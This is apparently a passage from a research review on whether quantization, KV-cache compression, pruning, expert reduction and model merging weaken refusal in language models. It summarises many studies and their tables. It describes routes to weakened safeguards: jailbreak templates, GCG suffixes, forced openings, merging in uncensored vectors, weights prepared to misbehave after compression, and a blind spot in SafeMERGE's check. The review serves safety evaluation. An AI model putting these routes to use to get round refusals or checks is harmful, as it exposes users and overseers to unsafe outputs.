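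The measurement worked less well for comparing different builds. MXFP4 and one of the random-noise builds lowered the measured value for Qwen2.5-3B by 0.61 and 0.66, nearly as much as the default 4-bit build, without a significant rise in harmful continuations. In the free start, the default build lowered the value by 1.42, and compliance didn't increase either. Across 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, the value's correlation with compliance was −0.44, which could be chance.

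For Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was −0.54 and barely statistically significant. But the build with twice the real rounding error, which refused far more often than the original, had a lower value when it should have had a higher one. Activations along the refusal direction help explain how a particular rounding error affects a model, but they can't yet replace testing its replies.

### Why the audits disagree

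The audits used different models, formats and judges. Prosvirnin and colleagues judged answers with a small model trained to grade responses to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

| Audit | Models | Formats | Judge | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Six, 1B to 7B | GGUF at 2 to 8 bits; 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ | Keywords and Gemma 3 12B; Claude Sonnet 4 rechecked a sample | Under 3 points at Q4_K_M and above; falls of 12 to 68 points in seven of eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds |
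| Prasad and Pal | Nine, from six families | 8-bit GPTQ, 4-bit AWQ | Panel of six models | Attack success the same or lower at 4 bits for seven of nine |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Six, 1.7B to 9B | bitsandbytes at 8 and 4 bits | StrongREJECT grader | Harmful answers changed by less than 3 points |
| Kaya | Three, 3B to 4B | 8-bit and several 4-bit formats | Qwen2.5-14B and Llama Guard 3; 800 hand labels | Two 4-bit shifts in opposite directions; none at 8 bits |

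If the sign of a shift depends on the exact rounding error, two builds of the same model can easily give different results. Two of these audits tested Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's, the refusal rates of the AWQ and GPTQ builds were 22.7 and 20.9 points below the baseline. In Kaya's, the AWQ build's compliance barely changed and the GPTQ build complied less often. The audits used different prompts, but also different conversion software and possibly different calibration data. The label "4-bit GPTQ" on a download page is therefore a poor guide to how a build will behave.

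However, Kaya's explanation can't account for falls of 50 points in Kadadekar's audit, because none of the six artificial errors of normal size moved either model by more than 7.3 points. Those falls need another cause, such as a faulty conversion or a change in chat formatting. Both audits found only small changes in refusal for Q4_K_M, which makes that result more convincing.

The choice of prompts also matters, because rounding mostly changes decisions that were already close. The margin of a decision is how strongly the model prefers one option to the other. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, studied 16 language models. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), they propose that quantization changes margins in a roughly linear way:

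new margin ≈ c × old margin + b

where c is usually below 1. With c = 0.8 and b = −0.3, for example, a margin of 2 shrinks to 1.3 and the decision stands, but a margin of 0.2 becomes −0.14 and the decision flips. Shrinking alone can never flip a decision, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive. Flips require the offset b or some random error on top.

Other researchers found less shrinkage. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested the formula on a small model that classifies instead of writing text. At 4 bits its margins hardly shrank (c was 1.01), but they moved down by 0.43 and became noisier. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantizing a reward model, which scores answers during training, as adding random noise of typical size σ to each margin. The chance of a flip is then about 31% for a margin of 0.5σ and 2% for a margin of 2σ. In every setting, at least 88.9%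 of flips occurred at margins below 2σ. The same formula failed for some language models acting as judges. It predicted that a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B judge would change 23.6% of its decisions, but the judge changed 37.6%.

In all these studies, the decisions that flipped were concentrated where the original model was unsure. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of questions, and those questions accounted for 90% of the flips under Q4_K_M and 86% under NVFP4.

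*QuantiBias* (2026) argues that refusal has wider margins than open-ended biased behaviour and so needs fewer bits to survive. That is plausible for blunt requests to a well-aligned model. The margin explanation fits both the small changes that Prosvirnin and colleagues found and Kaya's larger shifts on jailbreaks and forced starts, which bring many replies close to the boundary between refusing and complying. SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model in Prasad and Pal's audit, may have had more refusals near that boundary for quantization to overturn. An audit of well-aligned models on plain requests is therefore likely to miss weaknesses that a jailbreak would expose.

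Everything so far concerns ordinary rounding, but somebody can also deliberately prepare weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after compression.

### Damage to the chat format

A chat model uses special markers to tell the user's messages from its own, and quantization can impair its use of them. Park, Kim and Lee studied this in *Quantization Breaks the Format* (EMNLP 2026). Kaya reports that they tested GGUF builds by writing the start of compliant answers into the model's own turn, and that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

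Kaya found a related fault in the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B. In 10.5% of replies to 200 harmless prompts, the model failed to stop at the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message itself. It still did this in 8.5% of replies when Kaya converted the rounded weights back to 16 bits, so the fault was in the weights and not in the program that ran them. No other build that Kaya tested for this did the same. A judge that checks only for refusals could easily miss this fault.

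### Quantizing the key-value cache

The company hosting a model can also compress the numbers the model computes during a conversation. For each earlier token, the model stores two sets of vectors, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. In long conversations this key-value cache takes up most of the memory, and hosts can round it to fewer bits without changing the weights.

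*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026, presented at ICML) tested whether quantizing the KV cache weakens refusal in eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, measuring the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B was stable down to 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits.

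Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals of unsafe requests at 4 bits, but the damage was easy to detect. Its perplexity was already 1,803 times normal at 6 bits, and its instruction-following score had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Much of the output counted as compliance may have been nonsense. Damaged models can also refuse too much. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, while it lost 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe ones.

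Even 8-bit quantization sometimes weakened refusal. In vLLM, a popular program for serving models, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point cache format and 7.1% with a more precise one. Simulated rounding to an evenly spaced 8-bit grid had removed only 0.2%. Floating-point formats use some of their bits to cover a wider range of values, which leaves fewer for precision.

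Much of the damage comes from outliers. Suppose one channel (a single position in the key vectors) has values spread over a range of 30, and all channels share one 4-bit scale. Dividing 30 into 15 steps gives a step of 2, so all the values in a second channel that lie between −0.9 and 0.9 round to zero. If refusal depends on the second channel, that information is lost. With its own scale, the second channel would have a step of 0.12.

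Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou turned this into a test that takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor. It rounds one layer at a time to find the layer where rounding costs the most refusals, and counts how many other layers are also sensitive. It then compares a shared scale with separate scales for each channel in the worst layer:

per-channel reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale)

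For Qwen2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer of the cache to 3 bits with a shared scale eliminated 68.8% of refusals. Giving each channel its own scale reduced that loss by 54.5%, so about 31% of refusals would still have been lost. The recommended fix was to keep the first two layers of the cache in 16 bits, while for most other models it was to give each group of 64 channels its own scale.

| Model | Cache bits | Refusals lost before repair | After repair | Repair | Extra cache memory |
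|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | First two layers in 16 bits | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 7.3% | Scales for groups of 64 | about 3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 10.2% | 4.2% | Scales for groups of 64 | about 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | 7.6% | Scales for groups of 64 | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | 6.9% | First 15 layers in 16 bits | 47% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 19.9% | 5.4% | Scales for groups of 64 | about 3% |
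| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | 2.7% | Scales for groups of 64 | about 3% |

These improvements are large and require no retraining, but the theory behind the choice of repair is less certain. Under the theory, separate scales won't help when refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, and the per-channel reduction should then be below 30%. None of the eleven models scored below 50%. Group scales were the recommended repair for Llama-3.1-8B based on the test, but they increased the loss of refusals by 45.8% in a separate 3-bit experiment. The measure also doesn't count replies that change from compliance to refusal, so when the losses are small it can't distinguish a real shift from replies changing in both directions.

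In a companion ICML abstract, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, the same researchers argue that post-training, more than architecture, determines whether refusal is concentrated in a few places or spread across the network. If so, the way a developer aligns a model affects how well its refusals survive when someone else hosts it. But testing only the released weights won't reveal damage that appears when a host quantizes the cache.

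## Does removing weights or experts weaken refusal?

Unlike quantization, pruning usually leaves much of the network unchanged, so its effect on refusal depends on which parts it removes. An attacker can target the parts most important to refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko cite several studies in which removing 1% to 5% of neurons badly damaged safety but barely affected general ability. A developer who prunes to save memory or time may remove some of those parts by accident.

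### Two results from 2024

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that about 3% of an aligned model's parameters account for much of its safety behaviour, so pruning could weaken refusal by removing them. However, in *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found that moderate pruning made aligned models more resistant to jailbreaks, without any fine-tuning.

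Both can be true, because the effect depends on how the weights are chosen. One of the scores Wei and colleagues used comes from Wanda, a common pruning method:

importance = size of the weight × typical size of the input it multiplies

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the size of its inputs. Researchers computed this score separately on harmful and harmless prompts to find the weights that mattered for safety. Pruning for efficiency usually computes it on ordinary text and removes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose a weight of 0.04 receives inputs of about 1 on ordinary text and 20 on harmful requests, while a weight of 0.12 always receives inputs of about 1. On ordinary text the scores are 0.04 and 0.12, so Wanda removes the first weight. On harmful requests the scores are 0.8 and 0.12, so Wanda would keep the first weight. Alignment-aware probe pruning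 uses this difference.

The amount removed matters too. Removing 10% of the weights at random would remove about a tenth of the critical 3%, and the rest might be enough for the model to keep refusing. Removing 50% would remove about half of those critical weights.

A pruned model may also seem safer because its answers are worse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) deliberately removed weights involved in producing harmful content, then used fine-tuning and forced response openings to make the models comply. The pruned models often wrote numbered steps with nothing usable in them, or stopped before giving any method. A judge that scores usefulness would rate these models as safer, even though they hadn't refused.

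### Removing individual weights

In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed the smallest 10% or 20% of weights from six models and compared the pruned models' replies to 100 harmful prompts with the originals'. They conclude that compression systematically weakens refusal. But they report the share of prompts whose label changed and the share that changed from refusal to compliance, and subtracting the second from the first gives the share that changed from compliance to refusal.

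| Model | Refusals lost, 10% pruned | Refusals gained, 10% pruned | Refusals lost, 20% pruned | Refusals gained, 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

At 10% pruning, no model refused fewer prompts overall. At 20%, three refused slightly more and three slightly fewer, and even Qwen's net loss of five refusals could easily be chance. Mostly, prompts switched between refusal and compliance in both directions, with little net change. The labels are crude, since the detector counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal. Li and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal or capability after pruning.

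Heavier pruning does reduce refusal. In *UniComp*, Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) removed half the weights of two models with Wanda and with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. They either let the method choose freely which weights to remove or used the 2:4 pattern, which removes two of every four neighbouring weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. A higher XSTest score means less over-refusal.

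| Model and method | Harmful requests refused | XSTest | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 87.0% | 57.0% | 61.4% | 76.8% |
| Wanda, free choice | 77.9% | 61.5% | 40.6% | 19.5% |
| SparseGPT, free choice | 80.1% | 63.0% | 48.3% | 36.9% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.5% | 65.0% | 27.6% | 4.4% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68.3% | 65.0% | 28.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 91.0% | 54.0% | 71.8% | 86.7% |
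| Wanda, free choice | 85.9% | 51.5% | 67.0% | 75.8% |
| SparseGPT, free choice | 81.9% | 56.5% | 66.7% | 74.9% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 83.8% | 44.0% | 54.3% | 39.4% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 79.4% | 51.5% | 55.6% | 41.9% |

Refusal fell in all eight pruned models, but math scores fell further in all of them. By the time Llama had lost 27 points of refusal, its knowledge score was close to guessing. Ordinary benchmarks would therefore be enough to detect the worst cases, unlike with the 4-bit builds that refused less but kept their quality. Qwen pruned with SparseGPT is less reassuring, because it lost 9 points of refusal and only 5 of MMLU when any weights could be removed.

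The study's combined safety score obscures much of the loss in refusals. Llama pruned freely with Wanda scores 100.7% of the original because better jailbreak and XSTest scores offset the lost refusals. The jailbreak scores are unreliable because their judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 sampled replies, and several values also appear elsewhere in the same table, which suggests copying errors.

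Pruning without a fixed pattern does less damage, but it offers little benefit on ordinary hardware. A Llama model pruned this way still took up 15 GB and ran only 2% faster. The 2:4 pattern made it about 70% faster, so developers who prune for speed are likely to use the pattern that reduced Llama's refusals the most.

### Removing whole layers

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* tests four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters with between an eighth and a quarter of their layers removed. Their refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. The paper also averages the rate of refusing unsafe prompts with the rate of answering harmless ones, so a model that refused both kinds of prompt equally often would score 0.5. This average fell from 0.73–0.85 to about 0.57–0.72.

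These models were badly damaged in other ways. None kept more than 7% of its mathematics score, and the pruned Llama model produced readable JSON, a structured data format, for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it. The researchers didn't check whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, so some of the answers that replaced refusals may have been useless text.

Brief retraining on a mixture that included safety data brought the average back to within 4% of the original model's in all four cases. As with the earlier Qwen model, the balance between the two refusal rates still depended on the mixture. SmolLM2-1.7B refused 75% of unsafe prompts and 21% of harmless ones after retraining on equal amounts of each kind of data, but 43% and 8% after retraining on a mixture chosen by a planning algorithm.

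Reducing a model's depth may weaken refusal even when no weights are removed. A recurrent-depth model runs the same block of weights several times, and a host can save time by running it fewer times. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), running fewer loops raised the share of harmful requests the model helped with from 3.8% to 20.5%. A simple classifier could still detect harmful requests from the activations after one loop almost as well as at full depth, so the model still recognised harmful requests even though it refused fewer of them. Ordinary safety training made the model safe at low depth only by making it refuse 86.5% of harmless requests. Safety training at randomly chosen depths separated harmful from harmless requests much better. On one model, Huginn-0125, it kept the rate of help with harmful requests at or below 4.0%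 at every depth from 1 to 32 loops, with no loss of accuracy at full depth.

### Pruning to make a model safer

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, look for the weights that produce harmful answers and remove those. They collect a model's own safe and unsafe replies and compute Wanda scores on the first 50 tokens of each, leaving out the prompt. They then divide each weight's score on unsafe replies by its score on safe ones. The method removes a tenth of the weights in one component at a time, recalculates, and stops once it has removed 3% of the model. A search over several possible sequences of removals gave the best results:

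| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Over-refusal | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.1 → 7.1 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.1 → 7.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.8 → 7.7 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.9 → 8.1 |

Quality fell by about a point and over-refusal roughly doubled on Mistral-7B, though Si and colleagues call the loss of general performance negligible. Some of the safety gain therefore comes from the model refusing more requests of all kinds. Still, DPO left 17.0% of Mistral-7B's replies unsafe, and pruning needed half as much memory as DPO. Pruning also worked on the 8-bit copy, so it could be used to repair a model after quantization. Removing 3% of the weights left the model's speed unchanged, so the method isn't a form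 of compression.

Which weights are removed matters far more than how many. Removing 3% of the weights evenly across Mistral-7B in one pass left 11.2% of replies unsafe and lowered the quality score to 2.7.

### Dropping and merging experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores the experts in each layer for every token. The layer runs the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Developers can permanently drop experts, merge several into one, or run fewer of them for each token.

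Dropping experts could remove refusal if safety training relied on only a few of them. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that safety training can make a model look safe by strengthening experts that were already safe, or by steering tokens towards safer ones, without correcting the others. If a developer then drops the safer experts, the router has to send harmful requests to the uncorrected ones.

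Merging takes away the router's control over how much each expert contributes. *REAP the Experts* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which a merged expert outputs a fixed mixture of experts A and B. Leaving out the router's overall weight on the pair, the error is

(r − α) × (A's output − B's output)

where r is the share the router would have given A for this input, and α is A's fixed share in the mixture. Suppose A pushes towards refusal by 1 and B pushes away from it by 1. If the router gives A 90% of the weight on harmful requests and 10% on harmless ones, the outputs are +0.8 and −0.8. After an equal merge, both are 0.

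The available safety evidence fits this argument. In *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B while varying the proportion of safety data. Expert compression was highly sensitive to that proportion, and the expert-merging method HC-SMoE was the least stable overall. Quantization was generally more stable, though not neutral. Some heavily pruned models looked steadier on fairness benchmarks even though their replies to matched prompts had drifted further from the original model's. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of the safety loss is unclear.

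### Running fewer experts per token

A host can run fewer experts by changing one line of configuration, without changing the model's weights. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models, keeping about two thirds of the experts that normally run. They used 472 harmful requests, both plain and inside a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers. The table shows compliance rates and changes in percentage points for the seven models in their main test. "Rescaled" models adjust the weights given to the chosen experts so they always add up to the same total.

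| Model | Size | Experts kept | Rescaled | Plain requests | With jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14B | 3 of 4 | No | 7.6%, no change | 46.6%, +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 7B | 6 of 8 | No | 3.4%, −0.6 | 24.2%, +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B | 4 of 6 | No | 12.3%, +3.4 | 43.6%, +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 17B | 4 of 6 | Yes | 8.7%, +0.8 | 41.7%, +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21B | 3 of 4 | Yes | 1.7%, −0.6 | 6.6%, −0.6 |
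| Qwen3-30B | 31B | 6 of 8 | Yes | 1.3%, no change | 10.0%, −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 16B | 4 of 6 | Yes | 37.3%, −4.9 | 86.9%, −5.3 |

MMLU fell by less than two points, so a capability check would have missed the problem. On Qwen1.5-MoE, a test using plain requests would have missed it too. When human labelers counted only clearly harmful replies, compliance rose by 13.6 points on that model but by only 2.5 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which was not significant. General damage doesn't explain the effect, because a 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy but complied 8.5 points less often.

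Rescaling seems to matter. Without it, dropping an expert also shrinks the combined contribution of those that remain. When the researchers kept every expert but shrank their weights by the same amount, compliance rose on all three affected models. When they removed experts and restored the total weight, compliance rose only on Qwen1.5-MoE. A host might therefore avoid much of the damage on the other two models by rescaling.

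On Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 replies that became harmful differed from the original model's replies at the first token, which fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply. SafeStart therefore runs all the experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then uses fewer. This brought the jailbreak changes on the three affected models to between −0.6 and +1.3 points and kept at least 85% of the speedup at moderate batch sizes (8 and 32 requests). On 889 new requests, the rise was 0.6 to 2.6 points with SafeStart, compared with 5.8 to 21.4 without it.

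SafeStart depends on the model choosing its own first words. When a jailbreak dictated them, Ling-lite with SafeStart complied 12.5 points more often than the original model, compared with 6.8 points more for plain expert reduction. The researchers didn't try adaptive attacks. Hosts that serve many users at once may do better without expert reduction, because with 128 requests in a batch it sped up four of the six models timed by at most 5%.

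### Evidence from larger models

The largest model in any of these refusal tests is Qwen2-57B, which uses 14 billion of its parameters for each token. Its compliance under the jailbreak rose significantly only when Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues removed more than a third of the active experts. Szentmiklossy and colleagues tested models with 21 and 30 billion parameters, and the dense models pruned for efficiency have at most 8 billion.

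Capability results cover much larger models. *REAP the Experts* reports almost no loss in code generation after removing half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and from Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Von Rad and colleagues found that removing half the weights with Wanda cut the GSM8K score of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 71.0% to 46.0%, while the 70-billion-parameter version's score fell only from 93.0% to 85.9%. Larger models may also have enough spare capacity to preserve refusal, but the DeepSeek-R1 results cover only mathematics.

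## Do merged models keep their safety training?

Unlike compression, which approximates a single model, merging brings in changes from other models. A well-aligned model usually still refuses harmful requests that are stated plainly after a harmless skill is merged into it, but merging in a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses them makes the result less safe. The merged model can also inherit weaknesses that its aligned parent already had.

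### How a skill can overwrite safety training

Suppose safety training raised a weight by 0.02 and mathematics training lowered it by 0.06. Task arithmetic, the weighted sum of task vectors described earlier, lowers the merged weight by 0.04 when both proportions are 1, so the mathematics change more than cancels the safety change.

To resolve the sign conflict, TIES adds up the changes to a weight and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Here the total is −0.04, so TIES keeps the −0.06 change and discards the safety change. If DARE drops half of the entries, the safety change becomes either 0 or 0.04. DARE-TIES applies DARE first, then the TIES sign rule.

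The sign rule favours the model whose training moved the weights furthest. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tuned copies of Gemma-3-1B. One was trained on about 262,000 examples to refuse jailbreaks, and the other on about 9,000 medical prompts to rate how harmful a request was, from 0 to 3. The refusal task vector was four to five times as large as the rating task vector in every layer. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, compared with 88% for the refusal model alone. Accuracy at rating harm, however, fell from 77.0% to 12.9% or less. Guessing among four ratings would score about 25%, so the merged models had probably stopped giving ratings in most cases.

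When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the DARE-TIES merge refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 77.0% for the new refusal model alone. The other three methods still lost most of the rating ability, so size can't be the whole explanation. Size is still a concern for safety training because the DPO updates that Shiromani measured were tiny, so a merge with a heavily trained skill model could favour the skill over safety.

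### What 120 merges showed

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) gave the first clear warning about merging. As Choudhary and colleagues summarise it, merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. To address this, Hammoud and colleagues generated safety data and used it to optimise each merge. They measured safety with fixed prompts.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested more of the possible causes. They took three aligned chat models and separately added two task vectors to each, one for mathematics and one from a public "uncensored" version of the same model, whose makers had removed its refusal direction. They used four merging methods and five coefficients (the λ in the merging formula), which gave 120 merged models. Each model answered 400 HarmBench requests, and a reply counted as harmful only if two judges agreed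 that it was. This rule matched hand labels on 84 of 100 replies.

The table shows attack success rates on plain requests for merges made with task arithmetic.

| Model | Original | Mathematics, λ = 0.2 | Mathematics, λ = 0.6 | Mathematics, λ = 1 | Uncensored, λ = 0.2 | Uncensored, λ = 0.6 | Uncensored, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
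| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

On Qwen and Llama, the uncensored vector steadily raised the compliance rate, while the mathematics vector seemed to lower it. Mistral already complied with nearly half the requests, and adding either vector raised that share. The merging method made little difference, as the four methods gave rates within about 3.5 points of one another on each model.

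That agreement is less informative than it looks because each merge added only one task vector. TIES therefore had no conflicting signs to resolve, and linear averaging and task arithmetic should have been the same calculation. At λ = 1, both reproduce the fine-tuned model. The method can matter much more when developers combine several task vectors, as Choudhary and colleagues' DARE-TIES result shows.

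The apparent safety gain from mathematics was largely an artefact of scoring. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and its official check counts a reply as harmful only if it closely matches that text. Ma and colleagues instead used their two judges to score these replies. When they ran the official check on a sample of the copyright replies from the original and mathematics models, it marked none as harmful, whereas the judges had marked 21%.

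### Weakness that plain requests don't reveal

Models with similar scores on plain requests can differ widely under attack. Ma and colleagues used GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply, on 50 of the requests, chosen at random. Without an attack, the original Qwen2.5-7B complied with 24% of them and the original Llama-3.1-8B with 20%. GCG raised Qwen's rate to 48% but Llama's only to 22%. With the mathematics skill at λ = 0.6, GCG raised Qwen's rate from 10% to 28% and Llama's from 6% to 12%, though Llama's increase could be chance.

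They also tried six wordings of each request, five of them based on public jailbreak templates, and kept the reply that looked least like a refusal. The table compares these results with those for plain requests, again at λ = 0.6.

| Model | Original, plain | Original, templates | With mathematics, plain | With mathematics, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 76% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 54% | 14% | 70% |
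| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 64% | 2% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | not given | 8% | 22% to 24% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

Ranking these models by safety requires more than one attack. Gemma looked safest on plain requests, but the templates worked on it far more often than on Phi-4-mini. Testing with GCG alone would not have revealed this weakness, because GCG succeeded on only 4% of requests to the merged Gemma.

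Ma and colleagues conclude that merged models need adaptive tests. But the template attack uses fixed wordings, and one template alone succeeded on 74% of requests to the merged Qwen2.5-7B. A developer could have found that weakness with an ordinary list of jailbreak prompts.

Most of the weakness to jailbreak templates came from the original models. Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B were at least as easy to jailbreak before the merge as after. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) similarly found that merged Llama-2 models refused nearly all plain harmful requests but inherited their base model's vulnerability to attack.

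Other weaknesses appeared only after merging. Adding an uncensored vector to Phi-4-mini raised its rate from 12% to 42% on plain requests and from 16% to 72% under templates. Merging in a harmless skill can also weaken safety to some extent. Training Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions and merging in the result raised its rate on plain requests from 20% to 28%. Qwen2.5-14B's rate under templates rose from 54% to 70% after merging in a mathematics skill, but the difference is eight prompts out of 50, so it's only weak evidence that the skill made the model easier to jailbreak.

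Developers can test the original aligned model alongside the merged model to find out whether the merge caused a safety weakness. If it did, leaving out a bad task vector can fix it. If the weakness was already there, they would have to improve the aligned model itself.

### Using merging to restore safety

Fine-tuning an aligned model on a new task often weakens its refusals, and merging can bring some of them back. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, simply average the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from:

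merged weights = (1 − λ) × aligned weights + λ × fine-tuned weights

If a weight was 0.12 before fine-tuning and 0.08 after, λ = ½ gives 0.10. Merging this way needs no safety data and no further training. Farn and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned for reasoning, medical advice, coding and tool use. Merging often brought the attack success rate close to the aligned model's while keeping most of the new skill, and sometimes improved the skill. They didn't test jailbreaks, and they chose λ by task performance alone, so a developer who also measured safety might choose a better value.

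RESTA, from Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024), adds a separate safety vector to the fine-tuned model's weights. Farn and colleagues explain that the method computes this vector by training a copy of the aligned model on harmful data, then subtracting the copy's weights from the aligned model's. If a weight is 0.12 in the aligned model and 0.09 in the harmful copy, the safety vector's value for that weight is +0.03. Adding this to the fine-tuned weight of 0.08 gives 0.11.

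Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, change only some layers. For each layer, they subtract the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's to get a matrix V, which represents what alignment changed. They then score the fine-tuning update U:

score = cosine similarity between U and VVᵀU

Multiplying by VVᵀ emphasises the part of U that lies along the directions that alignment changed. If a layer's score falls below a threshold, usually 0.6 to 0.8, SafeMERGE averages that layer's update with one from a model trained on up to 2,500 safety examples.

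The table shows results for two models fine-tuned on GSM8K mathematics problems. "Harmful" is the share of unsafe replies to harmful requests. Interpolation is Djuhera and colleagues' version of Farn and colleagues' method, and SafeInstruct adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics |
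|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 11.3% | 73.8% | 14.2% | 54.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 28.3% | 78.2% | 22.1% | 77.0% |
| RESTA | 11.9% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 56.3% |
| Interpolation | 13.5% | 77.1% | 17.7% | 65.7% |
| SafeInstruct | 12.5% | 77.4% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.8% | 78.5% | 10.1% | 78.4% |

RESTA lost nearly all of the gain in mathematics. SafeMERGE did best, but it also used safety data, so SafeInstruct is the fairest comparison. SafeMERGE beat SafeInstruct by 3.7 points on Llama and 2.4 on Qwen. A developer who controls the fine-tuning could get most of the benefit by adding safety examples alone. Two of the SafeMERGE models gave fewer harmful replies than the aligned originals, but the tests used fixed prompts and didn't measure over-refusal.

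SafeMERGE's score also gives the same value to an update that exactly undoes alignment as to one that repeats it. The sign of the cosine depends on the inner product of U and VVᵀU, which equals the squared norm of VᵀU, so it is never negative and reversing U leaves the score unchanged. This may not matter much for harmless fine-tuning, which is what Djuhera and colleagues tested, but the method could miss a model whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed.

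LED-Merging (2025) uses gradients to find the neurons responsible for each behaviour and isolates conflicting updates. Ma and colleagues list it among the methods tested only on fixed prompts and a narrow set of models or skills.

Ma and colleagues' method, SubSafe-Merge, is designed to address the loss of refusals. It compares the aligned model with a public uncensored copy to find the directions that changed when refusals were removed, then deletes the part of each task vector that lies along those directions. For example, in two dimensions, if the second axis is the refusal direction, a task vector of (0.03, −0.05) becomes (0.03, 0).

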